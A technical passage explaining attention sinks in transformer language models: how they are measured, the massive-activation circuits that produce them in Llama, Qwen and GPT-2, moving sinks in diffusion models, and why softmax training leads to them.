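Causal language models have no [SEP] within ordinary text, and their most common attention sink is the first token. While trying to save memory, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) discovered how much these models depend on the first token (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*). When a causal model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. A simple way to keep the cache small is to drop the oldest tokens.

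Xiao and colleagues measured the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Perplexity was 5,158.07 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. When the researchers replaced the first four tokens with four line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, so almost all of the benefit came from having some tokens at the start, whatever they meant.

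In a second test, on 400,000 tokens of books, the damage varied between models. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | Recent tokens only | First token kept | First four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Without their first tokens, Falcon and Pythia got worse at predicting text but could still do it, while Llama-2 and MPT no longer could. Llama-2 was the only model that gained much from keeping more than one initial token. Xiao and colleagues suspect this is because its training texts rarely began with the same token, so several early positions came to share the role of attention sink.

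These results can fit the no-op reading, because removing a sink that contributes nothing can still do harm by changing every other weight. In the example above, removing the sink raises the weight on "tiger" from 0.1 to 1 and its contribution from 0.4 to 4. The same can happen in hundreds of heads at once. Clark's gradients wouldn't show this effect, because they hold the other weights fixed.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) separates the effect of the attention weight a sink takes from the effect of the value it passes on, using a small trained model whose task includes leaving some tokens unchanged. Setting the sink's value vector to zero gave a mean squared error of 0.0187, and replacing it with another sink's value gave nearly the same error. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value, while keeping all attention weights the same, raised the error to 0.500. Removing the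 sink and sharing its weight among the other tokens also hurt performance, mainly on the tokens that should have stayed unchanged. In this model, the sink works because it takes attention weight and passes on almost nothing. The experiment shows that training can produce a true no-op, but not that every sink in a large language model is one.

### How many heads have a sink

Xiao and colleagues showed sinks in attention maps, which are hard to compare across a thousand heads. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the pattern into a number. For each head, they averaged the weight that all $T$ tokens in a text give to the first one:

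$$\bar{\alpha}_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_{i1}$$

A head counts as having a sink if its average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3, and the metric is the percentage of the model's heads that pass. Gu and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment and computed the metric on 100 sequences of 64 tokens. At that length, the average would be about 0.07 if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, so the threshold is roughly four times that. The metric tends to fall as texts get longer, so figures are only comparable at the same length.

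| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0% |
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |

On natural text, nearly every head in LLaMA3-8B has a sink. The share of heads with one varied very little across 17 kinds of text, and it was still 98.85% after the model was trained to follow instructions. Sinks appear even in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, so model size isn't the cause.

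Most heads keep their attention sink when the input is random tokens. These tokens have no grammar or topic, so the first word's relevance to what follows, for example as the subject of the first sentence, can't explain the sink. Tests on natural text alone can't rule out that explanation. In Mistral, the share of heads that pass the sink threshold drops by 22 percentage points on random tokens, so the input does affect how many heads pass.

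Repeating one token tests whether the position is enough by itself. In the LLaMA and Mistral models it isn't. These models use RoPE, which adds nothing to the token vectors, so all the copies start with the same vector $x$. The weights sum to 1, so each head's output is the same for every copy, whatever the weights are:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x) = f(x)$$

The copies therefore stay identical in every later layer. Each has the massive activations that normally distinguish the first token, and the attention spreads across them all. A head in these models attends to the first token because that token's vector differs from the rest, not simply because it comes first. GPT2-XL adds a learned position vector to each token, so the first copy still differs from the others, and most heads keep their attention sink.

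The percentages count the heads that pass the threshold for a sink. A head that puts an average of 0.31 of its attention on the first token passes, even though more than two thirds of its attention goes to other tokens. The same head can also attend to the previous token or match words by content, so almost all heads in a model can have a sink without almost all of them being idle. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) therefore tests several measures of inactivity, including the length of the first token's value vector, because a weight near 1 on that token makes a head inactive only if the vector is near zero.

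In LLaMA3-8B, this condition seems to hold for the first token. Gu and colleagues found that its value vectors are much shorter than the average for other tokens, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found for [SEP] in BERT. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to give them high scores.

### What a first token can carry

In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends on nothing else in the text. If every prompt begins with the same start token, each head's $f(x_1)$ is the same in every prompt. The weight a head gives it can vary with the token the head is updating, but the vector cannot contain any information about semantic roles, such as who punched whom.

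*BOS Summary* (2026) removes this limit by letting the start token attend to later tokens while the model reads the prompt, leaving the rest of the attention mask unchanged. This improved reasoning about text and images in several models, so later tokens can evidently use information placed in the sink.

A constant vector from the sink can cancel part of what other tokens contribute. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in Llama-8B, the sink's value vectors tend to point against those of meaningful tokens. Suppose the meaningful tokens have a total weight of 0.1 and an average value of 1 in some direction, while the sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of −0.1 in the same direction. The head's output in that direction is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, but it would be 0.1 if the sink's value were zero. When the researchers set the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30, the outputs of weakly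 active heads moved towards the direction of the meaningful tokens.

*Contribution Weights* calls such sinks "information suppressors" and presents this as a break with earlier explanations. The finding does contradict the idea that the value might as well be zero, but it refines the no-op account more than it overturns it, because the sinks still make the head add less.

Results from models that process text, sound and video together are harder to explain if attention to the sink is a pure no-op. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes two interventions. Zeroing the main coordinate of the sink's keys reduced attention to the sink and lowered scores on two benchmarks in Qwen2.5-Omni and SALMONN2+. The same drop would be expected from a pure no-op, since the attention weight must move to other tokens. The other intervention strengthened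 the part of each head's output that lay along the sink's value vector, without changing the output's overall length, and consistently improved performance. There would be no reason to expect this gain if the direction of the sink's value vector were irrelevant.

### Catch, tag and release

Later punctuation marks and other later tokens can also act as attention sinks, and which ones do depends on the prompt. Unlike the first token, they can attend to the text before them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* found a group of such sinks in 11 model families. They arise mainly in the middle layers, last for a varying number of layers and draw less attention than the first token.

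Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, proposed that later sinks label groups of tokens, in a process they call "catch, tag, release":

1. Several tokens give most of their weight to the same sink.
2. The head therefore adds nearly the same vector to each of them, which serves as a tag.
3. The tag stays in their residual streams, where a later head can use it to pick out the group.

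They illustrate this with a two-layer model that must average the numbers after a separator and ignore those before it. Each token has two coordinates, one for its number and one for its tag. The table shows the steps of the construction for the input 7, 3, [SEP], 2, 4, 6, with a tag size of 100.

| Token | Start | After layer 1 | Weight from the last token in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (7, −1) | (7, 0) | 0 |
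| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| [SEP] | (0, −100) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) | 1/3 |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 99) | 1/3 |
| 6 | (6, −1) | (6, 99) | 1/3 |

In the first layer, every number after [SEP] puts nearly all its attention on [SEP] and receives [SEP]'s value, (0, 100), as a tag. The model is causal, so the numbers before [SEP] cannot attend to it and do not get the tag. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tokens with a large second coordinate and averages their first coordinates, which gives (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4, the correct answer.

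[SEP] is a perfect sink here, and its meaning contributes nothing to the average, but the model can't do the task without it. Zhang, Khan and Papyan conclude that tasks like averaging make the mechanism necessary. However, their theorem shows only that a model with these settings solves the problem, so other settings might solve it differently.

They looked for the same steps in Phi-3 Medium, an open-weight model from Microsoft. A head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs fell into two groups according to which sink each token attended to. The grouping was still visible in the residual stream at layer 17, so the tags persisted through many layers, but this does not show that any later head used them.

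To look for evidence that the model uses these tags, the researchers compressed it by half with three methods. One of them, OATS, preserves the simple matrix structure that they think causes sinks, and the other two do not. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the three compressed models performed similarly with no worked examples in the prompt. With up to five examples, the OATS model scored higher than the other two, one of which didn't improve at all. This fits the idea that tags help the model keep the examples apart. But the compression methods change weights throughout the model, so the loss of sinks is only one possible reason for the gap.

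The final version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, adds tests in which a simple classifier could read information from the tags, such as whether a statement was true. A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so these tests also don't show what the tags do.

We can choose between the two accounts directly by measuring the length of the sink's value vector. A no-op needs a short vector, or one that cancels the rest of the output. A tag needs a vector large enough for later heads to detect, like the (0, 100) in the example. The first token in LLaMA3-8B has a short vector, as the no-op account predicts. In Phi-3 Medium, the later sink had an extreme value in one coordinate, and the head copied that value to the tokens it had caught. Zhang, Khan and Papyan suggest that the no-op account describes the first token and that tagging describes sinks that depend on the prompt.

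*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* gives some independent evidence that sinks can carry information. It trained a classifier to detect false statements by language models, using scores computed only from attention maps. The classifier relied most on sinks whose value vectors have large norms.

Part of the disagreement is about what "sink" means. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a large attention weight but contributes little information. By that definition, a token that passes on a useful tag is hardly a sink. Gu and colleagues go by weight alone, so their method would count it. An attention map can't show whether a token meets the survey's definition, because it shows a vertical stripe in either case.

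### Sinks that move in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models allow a test of attention sinks without a causal mask. They start with a sequence of mask tokens, which are placeholders for missing words, and fill them in over many steps, recomputing attention at each step. Attention is bidirectional, as in BERT, so the first token has no special advantage as a sink.

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) found sinks in all three diffusion language models they studied. In LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, the sinks often stayed in one place for several steps and then moved or disappeared. In MMaDA-8B, they mostly stayed in place. The most common sinks were mask tokens and a whitespace token, which together made up 73% of the sinks detected in LLaDA.

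Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, measured the movement. At each step $t$, they calculated the average position of the sinks, weighted by the attention $m_t(i)$ that each position $i$ receives:

$$c_t = \frac{\sum_i m_t(i)\, i}{\sum_i m_t(i)}$$

They then computed the variance of $c_t$ over the whole generation. It was close to zero in the causal models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and orders of magnitude larger in the diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Averaged over all heads and layers, the sinks in the diffusion models drifted from earlier to later positions. Rulli and colleagues saw the opposite in individual Dream heads, where the sink began at the last mask token and moved left, so heads differ in ways the average doesn't show.

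Diffusion models also depend much less on any one sink. Rulli and colleagues found the strongest sinks in each head at one step and blocked attention to them at the next. For comparison, they ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Nothing blocked | 1 sink blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
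| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dream-7B | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| LLaDA-8B | 76 | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| MMaDA-8B | 54 | 53 | 54 | 37 |

Rulli and colleagues suggest that bidirectional attention offers other routes when a sink is missing, and that the models fill in only the words they are most confident about, leaving the affected ones for later. Alternatively, a second mask token may become the sink. The test is also weaker for a sink that moves, since the blocked token may no longer be the sink one step later.

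The moving sinks resemble no-ops in that their value vectors are short. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 others in each of two models. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. The sinks' vectors are still not close to zero, so a sink with an attention weight of 0.9 would contribute more than an ordinary token with a weight of 0.1.

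The same researchers then trained diffusion models with an extra token that every other token could attend to but that could attend only to itself. The token could not collect information about the text, yet it raised scores on seven of eight benchmarks in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and on six of eight in one with 1.5 billion. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, the smaller model's score rose from 35.21 to 48.91. Placing the token at the end of the text worked about as well as at the start.

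## How a trained model builds an attention sink

In LLaMA3-8B, nearly every head has an attention sink on the first token, even when the text is random. The first token's key must therefore match most queries, whatever that token is. In Llama and Qwen models, this match begins with a few extremely large numbers in the first token's residual stream.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first account of these numbers. It defines a massive activation as a number whose absolute value is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, the four largest values in one layer were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. Massive activations occurred in only two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly in the second of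 32 layers and stayed almost constant until layer 30.

The massive activations also hardly changed from one text to another, so they contain almost no information about the text. When they were replaced with their averages over 100 texts, Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. But the model does depend on them. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and cut the average score on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%.

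From the third layer on, Llama-2-7B's attention concentrated on the tokens with massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) worked out how these activations, which they call spikes, lead to this concentration of attention in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### The first token attends only to itself

Because the first token in a causal model attends only to itself, its update is simple to write down. Write $\tilde{x}_1$ for its vector after normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before it reaches the heads. The combined output of all heads in a layer is then

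$$y_1 = \tilde{x}_1 \sum_h W^V_h W^O_h$$

The sum is a single matrix that is the same for every prompt. Attention therefore applies a fixed linear map to the first token, while later tokens can receive a mixture that depends on the text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the map turns the first token's vector towards a direction that a feed-forward network then amplifies.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether any token can become a sink if it attends only to itself. They changed the attention mask so that a token in the middle of the text could not attend to earlier tokens, and left the mask unchanged for the other tokens. That token became a new sink in Llama-2-7B and LLaMA3-8B.

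The researchers attribute this to averaging. When a head mixes the values of several tokens, the differences between those values partly cancel, and the first token escapes this. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, put the idea into a formula. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and a shared component of length $c$, and that they otherwise point in random directions. If a head gives token $j$ the weight $\alpha_j$, the expected squared length of the mixture is

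$$c^2 + (1-c^2)\sum_j \alpha_j^2$$

With a single token, the squared length is 1. With ten equally weighted tokens and $c = 0.5$, it is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, so the length is 0.57. Peng and colleagues measured a similar decline in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the attention output's average length was 0.87 for the first token, 0.82 for the second and 0.59 for the sixty-fifth.

The second token's output is only 6% shorter than the first's, so length alone would be a poor way to recognise the first token. Another experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that direction matters. They turned a token into a sink by multiplying the difference between its attention output and the average value vector by a large factor. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor didn't produce a sink. Scaling the whole output also enlarges the part that all tokens share, which doesn't help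 distinguish one token from the rest.

### A feed-forward network amplifies one direction

In Llama-2-7B, the spike comes from the feed-forward network in the second layer. Llama and Qwen models use a design called SwiGLU, which computes two lists of numbers from the normalised vector $h$, multiplies them pair by pair, and projects the result back to the residual stream:

$$\text{FFN}(h) = \big(\text{SiLU}(hW^{\text{gate}}) \odot hW^{\text{up}}\big)W^{\text{down}}$$

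The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Since both lists depend on the input, their product can grow with its square. For the coordinates that spike, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the output depends almost entirely on how far $h$ extends in one direction $s$:

$$\text{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k (h \cdot s)^2$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is a constant set by the trained weights, and it is much larger for the few coordinates that spike than for the rest. If $h \cdot s$ were 0.5 for an ordinary token and 10 for the first token, the first token's output would be 400 times as large. The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the spiking coordinates, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

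The layers that follow typically add numbers 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the spike stays in the residual stream. Near the end of the model, one or more layers remove the spike by adding a number of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, this happens in layer 31 of 32. The spike can begin later than the second layer; in Qwen3-8B, it begins in the seventh of 36.

The formula assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked six models in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* and found this roughly true only in Llama-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, SiLU's output vector was only 16% as long as its input and pointed in a very different direction.

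Mao and colleagues derived a similar square law without the assumption. If one coordinate of the network's input is large enough, the output approaches a fixed vector multiplied by the square of that coordinate. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is coordinate 894. In one five-token example, its value was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the other four. When they fed the network random vectors, moving the largest number into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into either of two other coordinates did not.

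Li and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both traced the spike in Llama-2-7B to unit 7890 in the second layer's feed-forward network, using different search methods. Li and colleagues found that this unit writes mainly to a few coordinates, including 2533, one of the two that Sun, Chen and colleagues had reported two years earlier.

### Almost any word in first place produces the spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether the spike depends on a token's position or its meaning by placing each vocabulary item at the start of the input. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 items produced a spike. Across seven models, the share ranged from 98.40% in two Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in two Qwen3 models. The same items rarely produced a spike in later positions. Most of the items that produced no spike at the start were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose starting vectors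 had barely changed from their initial random values.

Different words enter a fixed linear map as different vectors, so the map alone does not guarantee this result. Training must also have shaped the early layers so that nearly all of these vectors end up with a large component in the amplified direction.

In a causal model, an attention sink on the first token can be mistaken for a semantic role. If the input is "Tigers punched the panther" with no start token, the agent comes first. A head that gives most of its weight to "Tigers" could look like an agent head, but almost any other word in that position would draw the same attention.

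Full stops and line breaks can reach the same state from later positions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace this to the normalisation before the early attention layers, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale factor. The starting vectors of these tokens line up with the scale factors, so their normalised vectors are unusually long. Many heads then put most of a full stop's attention weight on the full stop itself, whatever comes before it. Its update is therefore close to a first token's, and the feed-forward network amplifies it in the same way.

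This explanation doesn't settle why only the first full stop or line break spikes in Llama-2-7B, since later ones have the same starting vector. Models also differ in which tokens spike. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only on the first token in Llama-2-13B, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also found them on words such as "and" and "of".

### From a massive activation to a matching key

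Before the next layer's heads use the first token's vector, the model normalises it. Leaving out the learned scale factors, the normalised vector is

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\|x\|$ the length of the vector. No coordinate of the result can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ in absolute value. An invented example with four coordinates shows the effect of a spike of 2,000.

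| Token | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| "tiger" in first place | (2000, 1, −1, 1) | (2, 0.001, −0.001, 0.001) |
| "panther" in first place | (2000, −1, 1, 1) | (2, −0.001, 0.001, 0.001) |
| a later word | (1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, 1) |

The spike dominates the vector's length, so dividing by it shrinks every other coordinate almost to zero. The vectors for "tiger" and "panther" differ in two coordinates before normalisation but are nearly identical afterwards. In the third layer of Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the largest coordinate of the first token's normalised vector was 263 times the average.

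The key is the normalised vector multiplied by $W^K$. In the example, only the first coordinate matters, so the key is about twice the first row of $W^K$, whatever the first word is. Real models have a few spiking coordinates, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys usually lie in a space of one or two dimensions. The value is about twice the first row of $W^V$. Since the two matrices are separate, training can give the first token a key that attracts attention and a value that adds very little.

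A constant key attracts attention only if the queries match it. In heads with a sink, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the first token's key than to other keys. In heads without a sink, the queries are at least as close to the other keys, so attention can depend on the text's content.

The close match also explains how the first token's key can attract attention in LLaMA3-8B despite being short, as Gu and colleagues found. The dot product of a query and a key is

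$$q \cdot k = \|q\|\,\|k\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so a small angle can make up for a short key. With a query of length 10, for example, a key of length 2 and a cosine of 0.8 gives a dot product of 16, while a key of length 10 and a cosine of 0.05 gives only 5.

If the spike creates the sink, removing the spike should weaken the sink. Mao and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-3.2-1B by overwriting coordinate 894 of the first token just before the feed-forward network that creates the spike. When they set it to −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared, and the next layer's average attention to the first token fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. Some of the remaining 0.46 doesn't indicate a sink, because the average includes the first token's weight of 1 on itself. In a ten-token sentence, attention spread evenly across the available tokens would give an average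 of 0.29.

Setting coordinate 894 of the first token's vector to any value from −2.5 upwards, a range that includes ordinary tokens' values, did not affect the sink. Other parts of the vector must therefore help to produce the sink, although Mao and colleagues describe coordinate 894 as controlling the spike. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that an intervention on massive activations greatly weakened the sink without eliminating it.

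### Training models with sinks but smaller spikes

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether training would produce a sink without a spike, which interventions on a finished model can't show. They trained Llama-style models with about 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and varied the design. Their sink ratio is the percentage of heads with a sink by Gu and colleagues' measure, except that the sink can be any token in the first half of the text.

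The researchers changed the normalisation in three models. The first used "sandwich" normalisation, which also normalises the output of each attention layer and feed-forward network before adding it to the residual stream, so that no single step can add a huge number. The second used a variant that keeps this but normalises the attention input only for queries and keys. The third used DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately, so a large value in one coordinate cannot shrink the others. They kept the usual normalisation in a fourth model but trained that model only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of earlier text.

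| Model | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Predictions with long contexts only | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The three changes to normalisation cut the largest activation by at least 86%, but the sink ratio rose with DynamicTanh and fell by at most four percentage points with the other two. A sink therefore does not require a large spike. In the DynamicTanh model, the first token still served as the sink, but the researchers did not establish how. The long-context model had a spike ten times as large as the standard model's but far fewer heads with a sink, so a large spike is not sufficient to produce a sink either.

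Doubling the standard design's training data to 200 billion tokens also moved the two measures in opposite directions, raising the sink ratio to 63.3% and lowering the largest activation to 1,848.

These results are compatible with the collapse of Llama-2-7B when Sun, Chen and colleagues set its massive activations to zero, because its later layers had learned to rely on the spike. A model that never had a large spike can learn to create a sink in another way, and the table shows that its perplexity is no worse.

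Head size affects sinks more strongly. If queries and keys have few coordinates, a head has little room to separate the sink's key from the keys it uses to match content. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the number of coordinates per head in two ways. They first kept 32 heads per layer, then used fewer heads as the heads got larger, so that the total stayed at 4,096 coordinates.

| Coordinates per head | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Largest activation, 32 heads | Sink ratio, fixed total | Largest activation, fixed total |
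|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 315 | 30.8% | 1,750 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 829 | 41.1% | 1,916 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 2,112 | 44.1% | 2,523 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 46.0% | 3,818 |

When the number of heads is fixed at 32, larger heads also make the whole attention layer larger, which could explain part of the sink ratio's rise from 4.1% to 46.0%. Layer size cannot explain the whole rise, because the ratio also increases in the models that keep the layer's total size fixed, although mostly before heads reach 32 coordinates. Spikes grow along with sinks in both series, so changing the head size does not separate the two as changing the normalisation does.

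### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 has two features that Llama lacks. It adds a learned position vector to each token, and each head adds a constant vector $b$, the query bias, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, showed that the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, uses both to build its sink. With the bias written out, the dot product of a query and a key has two parts:

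$$q_i \cdot k_j = (x_i W^Q) \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j$$

The second part doesn't depend on $i$, the token the head is updating. If $b$ points in nearly the same direction as the first token's key, it raises every token's score for the first token by the same amount.

The first token's key comes to line up with the query bias in two steps. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the first position vector into a signal with massive activations in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. In later layers, the key matrices turn those coordinates into a vector that points in a similar direction to the query bias. The corresponding signals from other positions tend to point away from the bias.

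Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step on 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In the unchanged model, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first token an average attention weight of 0.563 across most layers. The table shows the percentage of that attention remaining after each change.

| Change | Attention left |
|---|---|
| Query bias set to zero | 44.7% |
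| First token given the second position vector | 3.0% |
| First two position signals swapped after the first feed-forward network | 6.2% |
| Raw position vectors swapped at the same point | 99.0% |
| First token's word vector set to zero | 99.7% |
| All feed-forward networks skipped | 50.3% |
| Key matrices cut off from the three large coordinates | 65.2% |
| Key matrices cut off from three random coordinates | 100.0% |

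In GPT-2, as in Llama and Qwen, the choice of first word makes almost no difference to the sink, but the position vector is essential. Replacing it removed nearly all of the sink, even though the first token could still attend only to itself. In Llama-2-7B, preventing a token from attending to earlier ones was enough to make it a sink, so the two models must detect the first token differently. The GPT-2 result is also consistent with GPT2-XL keeping its sinks when the input is one repeated token.

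Almost half of the attention remained without the query bias, and Ran-Milo and colleagues did not identify what produced this remainder.

### Why no single circuit explains every model

Peng and colleagues found a mechanism in newer Llama models that they call the "P0-Sink Circuit", after position zero, the first position in the input. As in Llama-2-7B, the first token attends only to itself, and within two layers the feed-forward networks turn its vector into a long one with a nearly constant direction.

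They tested whether the circuit depends on the special start token that Llama and Mistral models normally put before a text. If it does, removing the start token should remove the sink. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink on whichever token comes first.

| Model | All layers, start token kept | All layers, start token removed | From layer 3, kept | From layer 3, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
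| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 95.39% | 95.35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.32% | 79.49% | 91.53% | 90.85% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.14% | 89.78% | 96.71% | 96.69% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 87.91% | 1.92% |

In the Llama models, removing the start token reduces sinks only in the first two layers. By the third layer, these models have turned the new first token into a sink. Without the start token, Mistral-7B-v0.3 loses almost all its sinks and does not build new ones, so its circuit depends on the start token's own vector.

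Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral's training explains the difference. Mistral limits each token's attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, so later tokens in a long text cannot attend directly to the first token, which would make the model less likely to learn a sink based on position. They did not test this by training models with and without the window. Gu and colleagues also found that most of Mistral-7B's heads kept their sink on sequences of only random tokens, which complicates this explanation. A difference between versions of the model might explain the disagreement.

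In the circuits of both GPT-2 and Llama, an early feed-forward network turns a signal specific to the first token into a few very large coordinates, and the key matrices convert these into a direction that most queries match. The signal is a position vector in GPT-2 and, in Llama, an attention output that no other token has influenced.

Even the shared steps are not necessary for a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with attention layers in place of all its feed-forward networks, and 73.9% of its heads had a sink. Its largest activation, 637, built up over several layers instead of appearing in one. Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that no individual part of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary either, since other models form sinks without a query bias, without feed-forward networks or without position vectors.

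Some of these differences may be smaller than they look. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that a model without a query bias could get the same effect from a constant component in its token vectors, which the query matrix would turn into a constant part of every query. The calculation would be much the same but would use different weights. Anyone trying to remove a sink would still need to know which weights produce it. For example, setting the query bias to zero weakens the sink in GPT-2, but Llama has no query bias to change.

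## Why training produces attention sinks, and models built without them

Attention sinks form through different circuits in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, so the cause is probably something these models share. One candidate is softmax, which cannot give every token a weight of zero. Another is that attention mixes the tokens' vectors over many layers, which could make them too similar, and a sink reduces the mixing. Researchers have tested both ideas, partly by training models that have another way to switch a head off.

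### Softmax cannot switch a head off

Suppose that a head has three tokens to choose from and none is relevant, so each has a score of 0. Softmax gives each a weight of one third, and the head adds the average of three irrelevant values to the residual stream. Adding a sink with a score of 5 takes away nearly all of their weight:

| Token | Score | Weight without the sink | Weight with the sink |
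|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 5 | – | 98.0% |
| Irrelevant token 1 | 0 | 33.3% | 0.7% |
| Irrelevant token 2 | 0 | 33.3% | 0.7% |
| Irrelevant token 3 | 0 | 33.3% | 0.7% |

The three tokens now get about 2% of the attention weight between them, and the head's output is close to zero if the sink's value vector is. The sink takes little weight away from a token that matches strongly. If one of the three tokens had a score of 10, it would get 99.3% of the weight.

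The Gemma 7B head that attends to a preceding apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, seems to work this way. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the value vectors in one example and found that the start token's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest.

The example shows that a sink is enough to switch a head off, but there could be other ways. The values of the irrelevant tokens might cancel out, or a token might attend to itself and have a value of zero.

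### A task that cannot be solved without a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, ruled out these alternatives for one simple task. Each input has a start token, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. Every token carries a marker for its type, and all except the start token also carry random numbers as content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the trigger and all the ordinary tokens before it, and at every other position it must output zero.

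The theorem covers every one-layer softmax model that solves this task accurately. As the model's largest error shrinks towards zero, its weight on the start token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that an accurate model gives some ordinary token a weight of 0.2 at a position where the output should be zero.
2. That token's value must then be almost zero. Cancellation with other tokens cannot explain the zero output, because the model must also get shorter inputs right, where there are fewer tokens to cancel with.
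3. The same holds for a range of contents, so two tokens with clearly different contents must both have values near zero.
4. Put each of these tokens in front of the same trigger. The correct averages differ, but the two tokens contribute almost nothing to the output. The trigger's own value cannot make up the difference, because it points in the same direction both times. At least one output is therefore wrong.

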